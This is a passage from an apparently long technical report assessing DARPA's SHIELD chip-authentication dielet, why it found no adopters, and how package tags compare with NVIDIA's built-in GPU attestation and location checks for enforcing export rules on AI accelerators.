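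Level 6 also falls short of the original plan, because Northrop Grumman's last phase, which included trials at manufacturers, would have been closer to level 7. AFCEA described SHIELD as "in its final stages", so some of this work may still have been under way. If level 6 was the final result, the programme ended with a system that worked in tests but had not yet been proven in a working supply chain.

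A readiness level is also weak evidence of whether a factory can make the product cheaply. The Pentagon has a separate scale for manufacturing, and AFCEA reported no rating on it. A team could reach TRL 6 with a few hundred hand-placed dielets, without testing mass production.

### The follow-on proposed in 2020

A 2020 proposal would have continued the work under the Pentagon's Trusted and Assured Microelectronics programme. That programme combines several efforts to secure military chips, including accrediting trusted factories and suppliers, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Trusted and Assured Microelectronics* (2017). Engineers would have addressed weaknesses in the first dielets by extending the reading range to more than 3 millimetres, moving the dielet to a 12-nanometre process and improving its temperature sensor.

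The range would have made the most practical difference. At 3 millimetres a reader could reach through almost any plastic package, so an assembly plant could bury the dielet next to the host die. Operators would also not have to position the probe as precisely.

It would also have been the hardest change. The Illinois group's measurement implied that a reader needs about 25 milliwatts to power a dielet at half a millimetre. With the same coils, the power requirement grows with the sixth power of the distance:

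25 mW × (3 / 0.5)⁶ ≈ 1,200 W

A handheld reader cannot supply 1,200 watts, but a wider reader coil would greatly reduce the power needed. If the coil's width grows in proportion to the distance, the field at the dielet falls only sixfold for the same current, and the power the dielet collects falls by a factor of 36. The reader would then need about 0.9 watts, or around 5 watts if the wire is no thicker, because the wire would be six times as long and have six times the resistance. A battery could supply that for the fraction of a second that a check takes. A dielet that needed less power would reduce the requirement further.

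The 12-nanometre process could have contributed to this, though probably not much. Northrop Grumman had used GlobalFoundries' 14-nanometre process, and GlobalFoundries also offers a refined 12-nanometre version. If the proposal referred to that version, the dielet would have had a little more room and used slightly less power. Switching to it would also have required a new set of masks.

SHIELD was already most useful against recycled parts, and a better temperature sensor would have strengthened that defence. The sensor would have needed to count repeated solderings and stay stable through years of heat in a working machine.

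It is unclear whether the Pentagon funded any of this. In *Trusted and Assured Microelectronics Program*, a talk at DARPA's summit in August 2020, the programme's director, Casto, called microelectronics the Department of Defense's top priority for modernisation. Money for chip security was clearly available at the time, but the proposal had to compete for it with new factories, secure design tools and much else.

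### The search for adopters

DARPA rarely turns its own research into products, so SHIELD depended on a "transition partner", a company or government office that would pay for the remaining development. In 2019 Leef described three kinds of candidate to AFCEA, without naming any:

- A large defence contractor was considering SHIELD as a way to track the components in its systems.
- The managers of a major new military platform wanted to track their supply chain from the very beginning, before they had designed anything.
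- Some chipmakers that already sold security products were working with DARPA so that they could license the technology.

All three were prospects, and Leef reported no signed agreement. He also suggested uses outside electronics, such as authenticating medicines, rare wines and luxury goods. Bernstein and colleagues had ended SRI's part of their 2018 presentation by inviting the audience to become partners.

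DARPA's programme page now describes SHIELD as complete, which means only that DARPA's work is over. The page names no adopter, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because the page is an archived summary of goals. A defence contractor might also keep its anti-counterfeiting methods secret so that counterfeiters don't learn which parts it checks. The 2023 US patent for a reader fixed inside a computer builds on Northrop Grumman's dielet, so somebody still thought the idea worth protecting, though the patent isn't evidence that anyone made a product.

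SHIELD may have a few discreet users, but general adoption across the chip industry, which was Northrop Grumman's stated aim, would probably have been noticed. The system depends on buyers knowing which parts contain a dielet, so chipmakers that used it would have to tell their customers. If many parts carried dielets, distributors and repair depots would also need readers, and people in the trade would know about them.

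### Why chipmakers had little reason to pay

The simplest explanation for weak adoption is that one company pays for the dielet and another benefits. In SRI's plan, the customer was the chipmaker, which would send its chips to a SHIELD facility. But the main victim of a counterfeit is the company that builds it into a product. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) note in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* that contractors and system integrators usually have to show their government customers that the parts are sound, although other companies control much of a part's history.

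SRI answered that chipmakers lose money too. Bernstein and colleagues estimated that US chipmakers lose $7.5 billion a year in revenue, citing industry sources from 2012 to 2014, but did not explain the calculation. The figure is too high if it counts every fake as a lost sale, because the original manufacturer loses nothing to counterfeits of parts it has discontinued, except perhaps some reputation.

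A rough calculation shows how much the chipmaker's and the buyer's incentives can differ. Protecting a 50-dollar chip would cost an estimated 4.8 cents in a run of 100 million and about 3.05 dollars in a run of 100,000 (see the previous section). Suppose the chipmaker earns 25 dollars on each chip, and half the buyers who avoid a fake buy the genuine part instead. Each fake that SHIELD stops is then worth 12.50 dollars to the chipmaker. Suppose also that a fake costs the buyer 10,000 dollars in repairs and delays. The table shows how common fakes would have to be for protection to pay for itself.

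| Who pays | Gain per fake stopped | Break-even, 100 million chips | Break-even, 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | $12.50 | One fake per 260 genuine chips | One fake per 4 genuine chips |
| Buyer | $10,000 | One fake per 208,000 genuine chips | One fake per 3,300 genuine chips |

On these assumptions, a buyer of military parts should want the dielet even if fakes are rare, while the maker of a small run has almost no reason to pay for it. In principle, the buyer could pay three dollars more for a protected chip, but this is hard to arrange when the chip passes through several distributors or when the eventual buyer won't need it for 20 years.

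The split disappears if the buyer pays for the dielets directly. A defence contractor could attach dielets to a manufacturer's parts on arrival and check them at each later stage. This would not catch parts that were already counterfeit when they arrived, but it would catch later swaps and reused parts. This may be why Leef's candidates included a contractor and a weapons platform.

### Was defence too small a customer?

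The US military once had enough purchasing power to shape the chip industry. Testimony published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2015) describes a time when the military was a major customer, most of its suppliers' factories were in the United States, and parts built to military specifications were easy to obtain. By 2015, according to the testimony, this had "changed drastically". A chipmaker that sells mainly to phone and car companies has little reason to change its packaging for a customer that accounts for a small share of its sales.

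DARPA designed SHIELD with this problem in mind. The dielet needs no change to the host chip, so it means less work for the manufacturer than most security measures. The Pentagon can also pay for special treatment, as it does when it accredits trusted factories. Defence contractors already had to trace the origin of their parts, and RFID Journal reported in 2016 that this requirement could make them the first to adopt SHIELD. But contractors can also comply by using purchase records and laboratory tests, so the requirement creates demand for dielets only if they are cheaper.

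The military's small share of the market would have been a greater problem for the company making the dielets. The company might have to sell hundreds of millions of them to recover the cost of its masks, and military electronics alone would take many years to use that many. A supplier would therefore need commercial customers to reach the price that DARPA had promised, which helps explain Leef's list of medicines, wines and luxury goods.

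In the industry figures that Bernstein and colleagues cite, analogue chips made up 25 percent of reported counterfeit incidents, microprocessors and memory chips 13 percent each, and programmable logic and transistors 8 percent each. Many analogue chips and transistors sell for less than a dollar, so an extra cost of a few cents is a large part of the maker's profit. SRI demonstrated its dielet in a programmable logic chip, a type that is often expensive enough to justify the cost but accounts for fewer reported incidents than analogue chips.

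### A tag that few parts carry

A dielet also becomes more useful as more parts carry one. If only 1 percent of the chips a distributor handles have dielets, the distributor has to buy readers and train staff to check those few, and it still needs its old methods for the rest. Most distributors would wait until more chips had dielets. For chipmakers, a dielet adds little to the value of a chip while few customers own a reader.

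This need not rule out a gradual start. If a manufacturer put dielets in every copy of one expensive part, buyers of that part would benefit at once, even if no other chip had a dielet. A weapons programme could also require dielets in all its new components. The problem is more serious for spare parts from the open market, which come from many manufacturers.

Buyers can use some rival methods without waiting for chipmakers to adopt them. ChromoLogic's optical scanner, DTEK, screens chips by the natural patterns on their surfaces in as little as one second. According to Supply Chain Connect's *Three Technologies US Defense Agencies Are Using to Battle Counterfeit Chips*, Boeing and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory have both adopted it. A surface scan cannot reveal heat damage inside a package or check a secret key. Two customers are a small sample, but their use of a scanner about as fast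 as SHIELD suggests that the need for chipmakers' cooperation may have held SHIELD back.

Another alternative was a tag made of microscopic diamond dust, which a start-up called DUST Identity was developing, according to Route Fifty. A customer could apply the tag to a finished part as a spray, a dip or a sticker. The random arrangement of the diamonds serves as a fingerprint, and the dust is a by-product of the abrasives industry. These tags have no circuit to manufacture or secret key to load, and they avoid the difficulty of placing a bare dielet with a vacuum nozzle, but they lack the dielet's heat sensor.

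### Building security into the chip itself

Chipmakers could also do without a separate tag by putting the security circuits on their own dies, which DARPA was already considering for SHIELD. In 2018, Bernstein and colleagues suggested placing the dielet's circuit in spare space on the host die, in the streets between dies, or on the mask. They also suggested attaching dielets to blank wafers so that a factory could check each wafer as it moved through production. Most of these ideas would extend SHIELD to manufacturing, before a chip has a package tag.

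Leef also directed DARPA's next programme, Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon (AISS), which took this approach further. Companies submitted proposals in May 2019, and the work was to start that autumn and last four years. AISS was one of six new programmes in the Electronics Resurgence Initiative, DARPA's $1.5 billion effort to strengthen American chipmaking.

AISS aimed to make security a routine part of chip design or, as Leef told AFCEA, "as common as fluoride in water". Few companies employ specialists in hardware security, so DARPA wanted software that would generate protective circuits and fit them into a chip automatically. The designer would choose how much protection the chip needed, and the software would show the effect on the chip's size, speed and power use. A cheap sensor might get a few basic protections and a military processor many more.

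The programme also covered a wider range of attacks than SHIELD. Leef listed supply-chain attacks, side-channel attacks, reverse engineering, and malicious hardware, meaning a hidden circuit that an attacker adds to the chip and triggers later.

A dielet has no connection to the host's circuits, so it cannot defend the host against the last three, though it can record some attempts to image or open the package. Security built into the host die can use the host's power supply and communicate at full speed. It also costs nothing to place and cannot be moved to another chip.

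These advantages might lead the maker of an advanced processor to prefer on-die security to a dielet, but they matter much less for simple parts. An analogue chip or a transistor may have no digital logic to add an encryption engine to, and many factories make such parts on old processes, where the engine would be larger than the part itself. Manufacturers also cannot add on-die security to chips that already exist. AISS therefore did not cover a large part of SHIELD's original market, including the discontinued parts that first worried the Pentagon.

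AISS began when SHIELD was nearly over, so it cannot explain why SHIELD had no announced customer by 2019. A better explanation is that those paying for the dielet would not be the ones who benefited, and that any tag is adopted slowly at first. Both problems apply to cheap and expensive chips alike, and would have applied even if the dielet had met every technical target.

### How buyers check untagged parts now

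The methods that Thummala and colleagues describe in 2026 are similar to those the Senate committee's witnesses knew in 2011. A thorough laboratory examination takes days to weeks per device, so buyers still reserve it for small samples and parts that already look suspicious. They usually give the rest only a quick functional test.

Thummala and colleagues, whose work has Pentagon funding, want a check that falls between these two. It should be fast enough for every part and produce a result that a buyer can document. It also has to work on unmodified commercial chips that have no special security features, whereas SHIELD added such a feature to each chip.

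The proposed method measures the power that a microcontroller, a small processor for controlling devices, draws while it runs a standard program. Measurements from genuine chips are used to train a pair of neural networks. One network produces artificial power traces, and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. The second network then checks the trace of each new chip and flags any that look unusual. Flagged chips go to a laboratory for closer inspection.

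The approach has an advantage over SHIELD for old stock because nobody has to have tagged the part in advance. It can also look for altered software or hidden circuits, which a dielet cannot detect. But it needs known genuine chips for comparison, and these can be hard to find for a discontinued part. Normal variation is also a problem, because the measurements of a genuine but aged part can overlap with those of a counterfeit, as Thummala and colleagues point out about electrical screening in general. The buyer also has to connect the chip and run a program on it, while a dielet works on a chip that is switched off.

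The work is a proof of concept on one type of device, so it is further from routine use than SHIELD was in 2019. But it shows that the Pentagon was still paying for new ways to check untagged parts seven years later. These would have been needed even if SHIELD had succeeded, since older parts would still have no dielets.

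## A package tag compared with identity built into an AI accelerator

DARPA designed SHIELD for chips that cannot prove their own identity, such as transistors and old memory chips. By contrast, the AI accelerators that NVIDIA, the largest maker, now sells for data centres already hold a secret key in their silicon. Accelerators perform the vast numbers of multiplications that AI models require, and one can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Adding a dielet to the package would be worthwhile only if it did something the key cannot.

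### What an accelerator package contains

The package of a simple chip holds one die, while an accelerator package holds ten or more dies and stacks of dies. NVIDIA's Rubin graphics processing unit (GPU) has two compute dies with a total of 336 billion transistors. Each die is about as large as a chip factory can print in a single exposure, an area known as the reticle limit. TSMC's *CoWoS*, which describes the company's main packaging method for such chips, gives the area of 3.3 reticles as about 2,700 square millimetres, so one reticle is roughly 820 square millimetres. A compute die of that size has the area of 82,000 dielets.

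Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit around the compute dies. In Rubin, each stack contains up to 12 memory dies, and the stacks together store up to 288 gigabytes. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026), a review of a 2026 packaging conference, describes two compute dies with eight memory stacks as an arrangement similar to Blackwell, the generation before Rubin.

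The dies and stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet of fine wiring that connects them. The interposer can be silicon, or polymer and copper. It sits on a substrate, a thicker plate whose wiring spreads the connections far enough apart to solder to a circuit board. These packages are growing quickly. TrendForce (2026) reported in August that TSMC was making versions in volume with 5.5-reticle interposers, which measure about 4,500 square millimetres.

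The cooling sits on top of the dies, so anything added there takes space from it. Some packages have a metal lid, with a cold plate (a metal block with liquid flowing through it) pressed against the lid. Others have no lid, and the cold plate presses on the dies through a thin layer of heat-conducting material. Ahmad and colleagues report a TSMC test in which a lidded package removed 1.9 to 2.3 kilowatts of heat and a lidless one 2.5 to 3.0 kilowatts. A third version, with water flowing between tiny pillars on the back of the silicon, removed up to 5.3 kilowatts.

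### The key in the compute die

Much of NVIDIA's security design is secret. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it for the H100, a GPU from the generation before Blackwell, by intercepting messages between the GPU and its software and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents and published code. NVIDIA burns a device identity key into fuses on the die during manufacture, and only one security processor inside the GPU can read it. At start-up the GPU derives a second key, the attestation key, from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. The GPU signs its reports with this key, and altered firmware would produce a different one.

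A check relies on certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular device or authority. It goes as follows:

1. A program on the server, the verifier, collects a chain of five certificates. Two come from the GPU and three from its driver, the software that operates the GPU.
2. The verifier replaces the last certificate, NVIDIA's root, with its own stored copy, so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one. It then checks the signatures along the chain and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
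3. The GPU sends a report signed with its attestation key. The report has 64 records, each with a cryptographic fingerprint of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each version of its driver and firmware.

As in SHIELD, a fresh number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the result of the check includes this number and the certificates' expiry date and revocation status. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the same procedure for a single Blackwell GPU.

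This design avoids the main weakness of SHIELD's shared keys. The verifier needs only public keys, and NVIDIA publishes its certificates online, so nobody can impersonate a GPU by breaking into a verifier. An attacker would have to steal one of NVIDIA's certificate-signing keys, and could then certify devices that NVIDIA never made.

The GPU's attestation report also includes the firmware and settings in use. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. But the report does not describe the GPU's work, so two GPUs with the same firmware and settings would give the same fingerprints even if one were training a large model and the other forecasting the weather. The check also typically happens only once, at start-up, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*,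 although an operator could repeat it.

### What the built-in key cannot do

A GPU cannot attest while it is still in its box. Intel, whose Trust Authority service also checks NVIDIA's GPUs, specifies that the driver must be running on the server that contains the GPU. To check a crate of accelerators, a distributor would have to install each one in a compatible server, start the server and load the software. If each accelerator contained a dielet, the distributor could check them in the warehouse without installing them.

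The result also depends on NVIDIA, which puts the keys in the chips, signs the certificates and publishes the reference values. Outsiders can inspect little of this process, so a buyer or a government has to take much of it on trust. For example, Gu and colleagues could not establish which of two security processors produces the attestation report, because an NVIDIA talk named one and the company's patents named the other. They point out that this makes no difference to security, since NVIDIA's design treats both as trusted.

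*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) raises the same objection and adds that attestation does not reveal where a machine is. It proposes identifying a GPU by small differences in access time across its memory, which any user can measure with an ordinary program and without a key from NVIDIA. Like a PUF, the method identifies the die by its own physical properties, so there is no separate tag to move, though it still needs a running GPU.

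Finally, a well-equipped laboratory could extract the key. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats the design addresses. Gu and colleagues also exclude attackers who open the package and probe the wiring inside, though they consider this difficult and likely to destroy the silicon. An attacker who succeeded would have one GPU's identity, which NVIDIA could revoke.

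### A security chip with wires to the accelerator

A separate security chip is an intermediate option between a key in the compute die and an unconnected dielet. NVIDIA already uses such chips outside the GPU package. Gu and colleagues describe a Microchip controller, present in some systems, that checks the firmware of the GPU's first security processor before that processor starts. In NVIDIA's network switch trays, the signing key is stored in a trusted platform module (TPM), a standard type of security chip. NVIDIA has an authority at each manufacturing facility certify the key, with a chain of certificates leading to the company's root.

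A manufacturer could put a similar chip inside the accelerator package as a chiplet, a small die that shares a package with others. Packaging plants already embed small pieces of silicon. TSMC, for example, puts silicon bridges and separate capacitors inside its largest interposers. Ahmad and colleagues describe a Marvell test package with 24 embedded pieces: six optical chips, six bridges and 12 capacitors. None of these pieces has a security function, so it is an inference that a security chiplet would be as easy to embed. A security chiplet would need far fewer wires than a memory stack.

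The wires would allow a much closer binding than SHIELD's. During assembly, the compute die could record the chiplet's public key in its fuses, and the chiplet could record the compute die's public key. Each would then challenge the other at every start-up. If someone moved the chiplet to another package, it and the new compute die would reject each other. The chiplet would be useless there even if it survived the move, so it would not need to break as a passive dielet does.

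However, a compute die that can take part in such an exchange has a secret of its own, so it could identify itself without the chiplet. The chiplet could still be useful for three other reasons. First, a separate company or a public body could make it and issue its identity, so a buyer would not depend entirely on the accelerator's maker. Second, a chiplet on an older process can have rewritable memory for counters or an event log, while leading-edge compute dies are generally limited to fuses. Third, a small chip can run on very little power, so a reader could check it while the accelerator is off.

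A designer who only wants to tie the identity more closely to the silicon would do better to improve the compute die. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* describes a PUF whose cells are spread through many blocks of a chip, so that the identity comes from the whole die rather than one corner. Each bit takes the space of six simple logic gates, so a 256-bit identity would need about 1,500 gates plus control circuits, which is negligible in a chip with hundreds of billions of transistors.

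### The three options side by side

The table's first column describes what NVIDIA's GPUs do now. The other two columns are engineering inference, because NVIDIA has not described a security chiplet inside its GPU packages and SHIELD's contractors published no test on an accelerator.

| | Key in the compute die | Wired security chiplet | Unconnected dielet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues the identity | The accelerator's maker | The maker, or an outside body that the maker agrees to | Whoever supplies dielets and runs the server |
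| Readable with the power off | No | Yes, if it has its own antenna or contacts | Yes, if a reader can get close enough |
| Reports on computation | Firmware and settings, but not the workload | Only what the compute die passes to it | No |
| Binding to the compute die | Part of the same silicon | Close, if each checks the other's key | Depends on glue, fragility and an honest record |
| Replacing the identity | The fused key is permanent; a new one means a new die | Opening a finished package, then pairing the new chiplet | Attaching another dielet and changing the server's record |

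The last row matters if a key leaks, because the owner will want to replace it. This is easiest with a dielet and impossible with a key in fuses. NVIDIA could only revoke the certificate, which would leave a working accelerator unable to attest. But an identity that is easy to replace also helps a dishonest owner, who could try to disguise a stolen accelerator by scraping off its dielet, gluing on another and looking for a way to get the new one into the record.

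Another advantage of the dielet is that anyone who has an accelerator can add one to it, even if that accelerator model has no key of its own. The other two options need the maker's cooperation before the package leaves the factory.

For a running accelerator, the key in the die is better in almost every respect. A package tag is worth considering mainly for accelerators in storage or transit, and for checks by someone who does not want to rely on the maker alone.

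### Where a dielet could go

SRI's ceramic package has a well for the dielet, but an accelerator package has no similarly convenient place for one. A reader has to come within about half a millimetre of the dielet, and metal covers most of the accelerator package.

Even very thin metal stops the signal. At 5.8 gigahertz, the frequency of Northrop Grumman's dielet, a radio field falls to 37 percent of its strength for every 0.86 micrometres of copper it passes through. An ordinary 35-micrometre copper layer in a circuit board would weaken the field by a factor of more than 10^17, and a copper lid is usually at least a millimetre thick. A more powerful reader cannot make up for such a loss. Reading from below fails too, because the board under an accelerator has many copper layers to carry power and is thicker than the reading distance.

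The table lists the main positions.

| Position of the dielet | Access for a reader | How closely it is bound to the compute die |
|---|---|---|
| On the back of the compute die | Only with the lid or cold plate off | Closely; removing it could damage the die |
| In the plastic between the dies | Only with the lid or cold plate off | Closely |
| On an exposed edge of the substrate | From the side or above, with the server open | Less closely; someone could cut off the edge |
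| On the underside of the substrate | Only before the package goes onto a board | Less closely |
| On the outside of a lid | Only while no cold plate is in place | Weakly; it comes off with the lid |
| On the circuit board beside the package | Easy, with the server open | Weakly; it identifies the board |

The last two columns trade off against each other because a thief can reach the dielet by the same clear path that a reader needs. The substrate edge is probably the best compromise, if the lid or the metal frame that stiffens many large packages leaves some of it bare. Wiring deeper in the substrate would still weaken the signal, so the manufacturer would have to keep copper away from a small area around the dielet.

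A dielet on the back of a compute die would obstruct little heat. The compute dies in TSMC's lidded test package covered about half of the interposer, so they gave off up to 1.7 watts per square millimetre. A dielet would sit in the path of less than 0.02 watts, which could flow around it. But the layer between the die and the cold plate is thin, and a 20- or 30-micrometre lump could hold the two surfaces apart or press on the silicon. In packages where water flows over the die, the dielet would also have to survive under water.

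Gong and colleagues, the Illinois and Carnegie Mellon team that worked on SHIELD's wireless links, developed two ideas that could help. One is a range extender, a set of extra coils that relays energy to the dielet with a transfer of −42 decibels over 10 centimetres. A reader would therefore need about 0.8 watts to deliver the 50 microwatts that a dielet uses, and a battery can supply that. The team planned to make the extender on a flexible sheet, which might carry the signal from the dielet to the edge of the package. However, it could not carry the signal through a lid, and a strip of coils between hot silicon and a cold plate would cause other problems.

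Their other idea was to send power and data by ultrasound, which passes through metal. A sensor in the package turns the vibrations into an electrical signal. They tested it under plastic covers of various thicknesses, so it has yet to be shown to work through a metal lid, thermal paste and a cold plate full of moving water.

A designer could also leave an opening for the radio signal. The plastic of the package would have covered Marvell's optical chips, so according to Ahmad and colleagues, the company placed a block of silicon or glass over each optical connection before moulding to keep a path to the surface. A glass block over a dielet would similarly let radio through, if the lid and cold plate also had a gap above it.

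All of these positions except the underside assume that an inspector can stand in front of the open machine. A server like the one Gu and colleagues used contains eight GPUs. If shutting it down, pulling it out, finding the dielets and putting everything back took five minutes per GPU, one person would need 833 hours to check 10,000 accelerators, and the operator would lose computing time. Attestation over a network could check the same 10,000 in parallel while they stayed in their racks. A dielet is much more practical before installation, when the accelerators are in a warehouse or at a border and have no power for attestation.

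### A heat record on a hot chip

On an accelerator, SHIELD's heat sensor would record a more complicated heating history during assembly than on a simple chip. TrendForce describes two assembly stages, in which the plant bonds the dies to the interposer and then the interposer to the substrate. Soldering the package to a board adds a third. A dielet inserted at the start would register the heat from all three stages and any repairs. Draper's method can handle this because it compares each reading with the last accepted one. A manufacturer could also add the dielet after the first two stages to avoid exposing it to their heat.

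Years of operation are a harder problem. If Draper's sensor lost charge as fast as flash memory, a week at 100 °C would drain as much charge as one soldering. Five years at that temperature on top of a busy die would then equal about 250 solderings, and the record would be worthless. At 60 °C the charge would leak about 60 times more slowly, so five years would equal four solderings. The cooler edge of the substrate is therefore a better place for the sensor too, unless the sensor holds its charge as well as Draper expected.

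Even a perfect sensor would fail to detect the easiest way to move an accelerator. The H100s that Gu and colleagues tested are modules, in which the GPU package is mounted on its own small board, which plugs into the server. A technician can move the module to another machine without melting any solder. The sensor would show that someone had removed the package from its module, for repair or resale, but not that the whole module had gone to a new owner.

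### Which of SHIELD's limits a higher price removes

DARPA's one-cent target hardly matters for an accelerator. Serge Leef of DARPA told AFCEA that existing security devices start at 25 cents, which is less than 0.001 percent of the price of a 30,000-dollar accelerator. A ten-dollar tag would add about 0.03 percent. The following changes are engineering inference, but they use ordinary technology.

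The tag could be larger, since a square millimetre of silicon costs only about 6 to 14 cents at 4,000 to 10,000 dollars per wafer. A tag one millimetre across has 100 times the area of a dielet, so it has room for test pads, a larger memory and better sensors, and ordinary machines can place it. Its antenna can enclose 100 times the area and collect 100 times the voltage in the same field. If the useful reading distance is limited to five coil diameters, it rises from half a millimetre to five millimetres. However, a larger tag is easier to remove in one piece, so its designers could not rely as much on fragility.

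An identity circuit built into an accelerator could use public-key signatures, which would let buyers check the accelerator offline. If making one signature takes 50 microjoules, a dielet with 50 microwatts would need a full second, during which the operator must hold the probe still. The accelerator's circuit, with five milliwatts, would finish in a hundredth of a second.

The tag could also be wired into the package. DARPA ruled out wires to spare chipmakers a redesign, but accelerator makers design a new package for each generation anyway. Wires would let the tag and the compute die check each other, and could also solve the problem of metal interfering with wireless reading. A bank card's chip can communicate through metal contacts or an antenna several centimetres across. Similarly, an accelerator's security chip could sit deep in the package and connect to an antenna or a pair of contacts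 at the edge of the module. An inspector could then read it with the power off and without touching the cold plate.

Someone could cut those wires and connect a different chip to the antenna, so a powered-off check would be provisional until the buyer confirmed it after installation. At that point, the compute die could show that it was still connected to the same security chip. A tag with these features would serve the same purpose as the SHIELD dielet but have little else in common with it.

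Some limits do not relax as the host becomes more valuable, because damaging it while inserting the tag also costs more. TrendForce reports that TSMC's yields for its 5.5-reticle packages consistently exceed 98 percent. If inserting a tag lowered the yield by a tenth of a percentage point, it would cost about 30 dollars per 30,000-dollar accelerator, valuing the lost packages at their selling price. The maker would probably prefer to attach the tag to the module's board, where a mistake is cheap to fix but the binding to the compute die is weak.

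An attacker can also justify spending more to defeat a tag on an expensive chip, so the tag's security should not depend on how hard it is to move to another chip. Either the compute die needs to be able to recognise the tag, or a trustworthy record needs to link the tag to something measurable in the die, such as the memory timings that *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* proposes.

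## What package tags could verify under rules on AI chips

In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a data centre in Shanghai had installed a rack of 72 NVIDIA Blackwell chips, which US export rules bar from China. A Chinese company had pledged the rack as security for a $14 million loan, according to Stan's *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (2026). Bloomberg identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents. Gigabyte, the rack's Taiwanese maker, traced the numbers to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte said it did not know how the equipment had got to Shanghai. It also said it had shipped the racks to Malaysia under an export licence, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were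 Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026).

None of these reports suggests that the chips were fake. If each had contained a working SHIELD dielet, all 72 would have passed an authenticity check in Shanghai just as in Malaysia.

### Four claims about one accelerator

A regulator might want to check four claims about an accelerator: that it is genuine, that it is on an official register with a named holder, that it is at its declared site, and that the holder uses it as declared. The table applies these claims to the Shanghai rack, assuming every chip in it had a dielet and an entry on such a register.

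| Claim | What a dielet contributes | Result for the Shanghai rack |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is genuine | A correct answer to the server's challenge, if someone honest inserted the dielet | Pass |
| It is on the register | An identity number that the server can look up | Pass, with the Malaysian customer as the holder |
| It is at its declared site | Nothing by itself; an inspector on the spot can compare the chip with the register | A mismatch, if an inspector gets into the building |
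| It is used as declared | Nothing | No information |

The serial numbers alone were enough to trace the rack to Malaysia. They appeared in financing records, where the people who wrote them down had little reason to falsify them. A holder who expected an investigation could have altered the labels. A dielet would make this deception much harder, but it would not have led anyone to the building in Shanghai.

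Confirming that a chip is in the right place also doesn't show who is using it. If the rack had stayed in Malaysia, a Chinese company could still have rented it over the internet. The US Commerce Department issued a rule against such arrangements in November 2026. The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). To enforce it, officials need customer records and contracts, which a tag in the package can't supply.

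### Checking location over the internet

A running accelerator can give some evidence of where it is, because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends it a fresh number, and the accelerator signs the number and sends it back. If the round trip takes time t and the speed of light is c, the distance d between the two satisfies

d ≤ ct/2

This gives a limit of 150 kilometres for each millisecond of round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre are slower and cover about 100 kilometres and back in that time. The holder can make the accelerator seem farther away by delaying its reply, but he can't make it seem closer because he can't make the reply arrive early. Shanghai is about 3,750 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so the round trip between a server in Kuala Lumpur and the rack in Shanghai would take at least 25 milliseconds. An accelerator in the same city as the server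 could reply in a few milliseconds.

Cables seldom run straight, and the equipment along the way adds delays. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from Shanghai, but not two data centres in the same city.

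A dielet could take part in a location check based on response time only through a reader fixed inside the server that holds the chip. At Northrop Grumman's data rates, the radio exchange alone takes 23 milliseconds. The remote server running the check could subtract that time, but if the chip's holder found a way to make the dielet answer faster, each millisecond saved could hide another 100 kilometres of fibre between the two servers.

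NVIDIA's tool, Fleet Intelligence, uses the key in the GPU instead. The operator installs a small program on each server, according to an NVIDIA technical post. The program runs an attestation check every day or on demand, and NVIDIA's service verifies the result. Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* describes the location check as an optional test of response times. The tool can report a GPU in a forbidden region but cannot switch it off, according to TechSpot.

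On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI computing, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. For comparison, by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). NVIDIA has not disclosed a start date for the requirement or any penalties for ignoring it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so the tool cannot use it to verify the identity of older H100s and H200s.

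Fleet Intelligence might not have detected the resale directly, because the new holder in Shanghai could have deleted the software or kept the rack off the internet. But if the Malaysian customer had been running it, 72 GPUs would then have stopped reporting, and that would have been a reason to ask to see them.

Neither NVIDIA's announcement nor its technical post proposes a package tag.

### What the US Chip Security Act would require

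The Chip Security Act would require some form of check on exported accelerators. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed that bill, although it has passed an annual defence bill every year for half a century.

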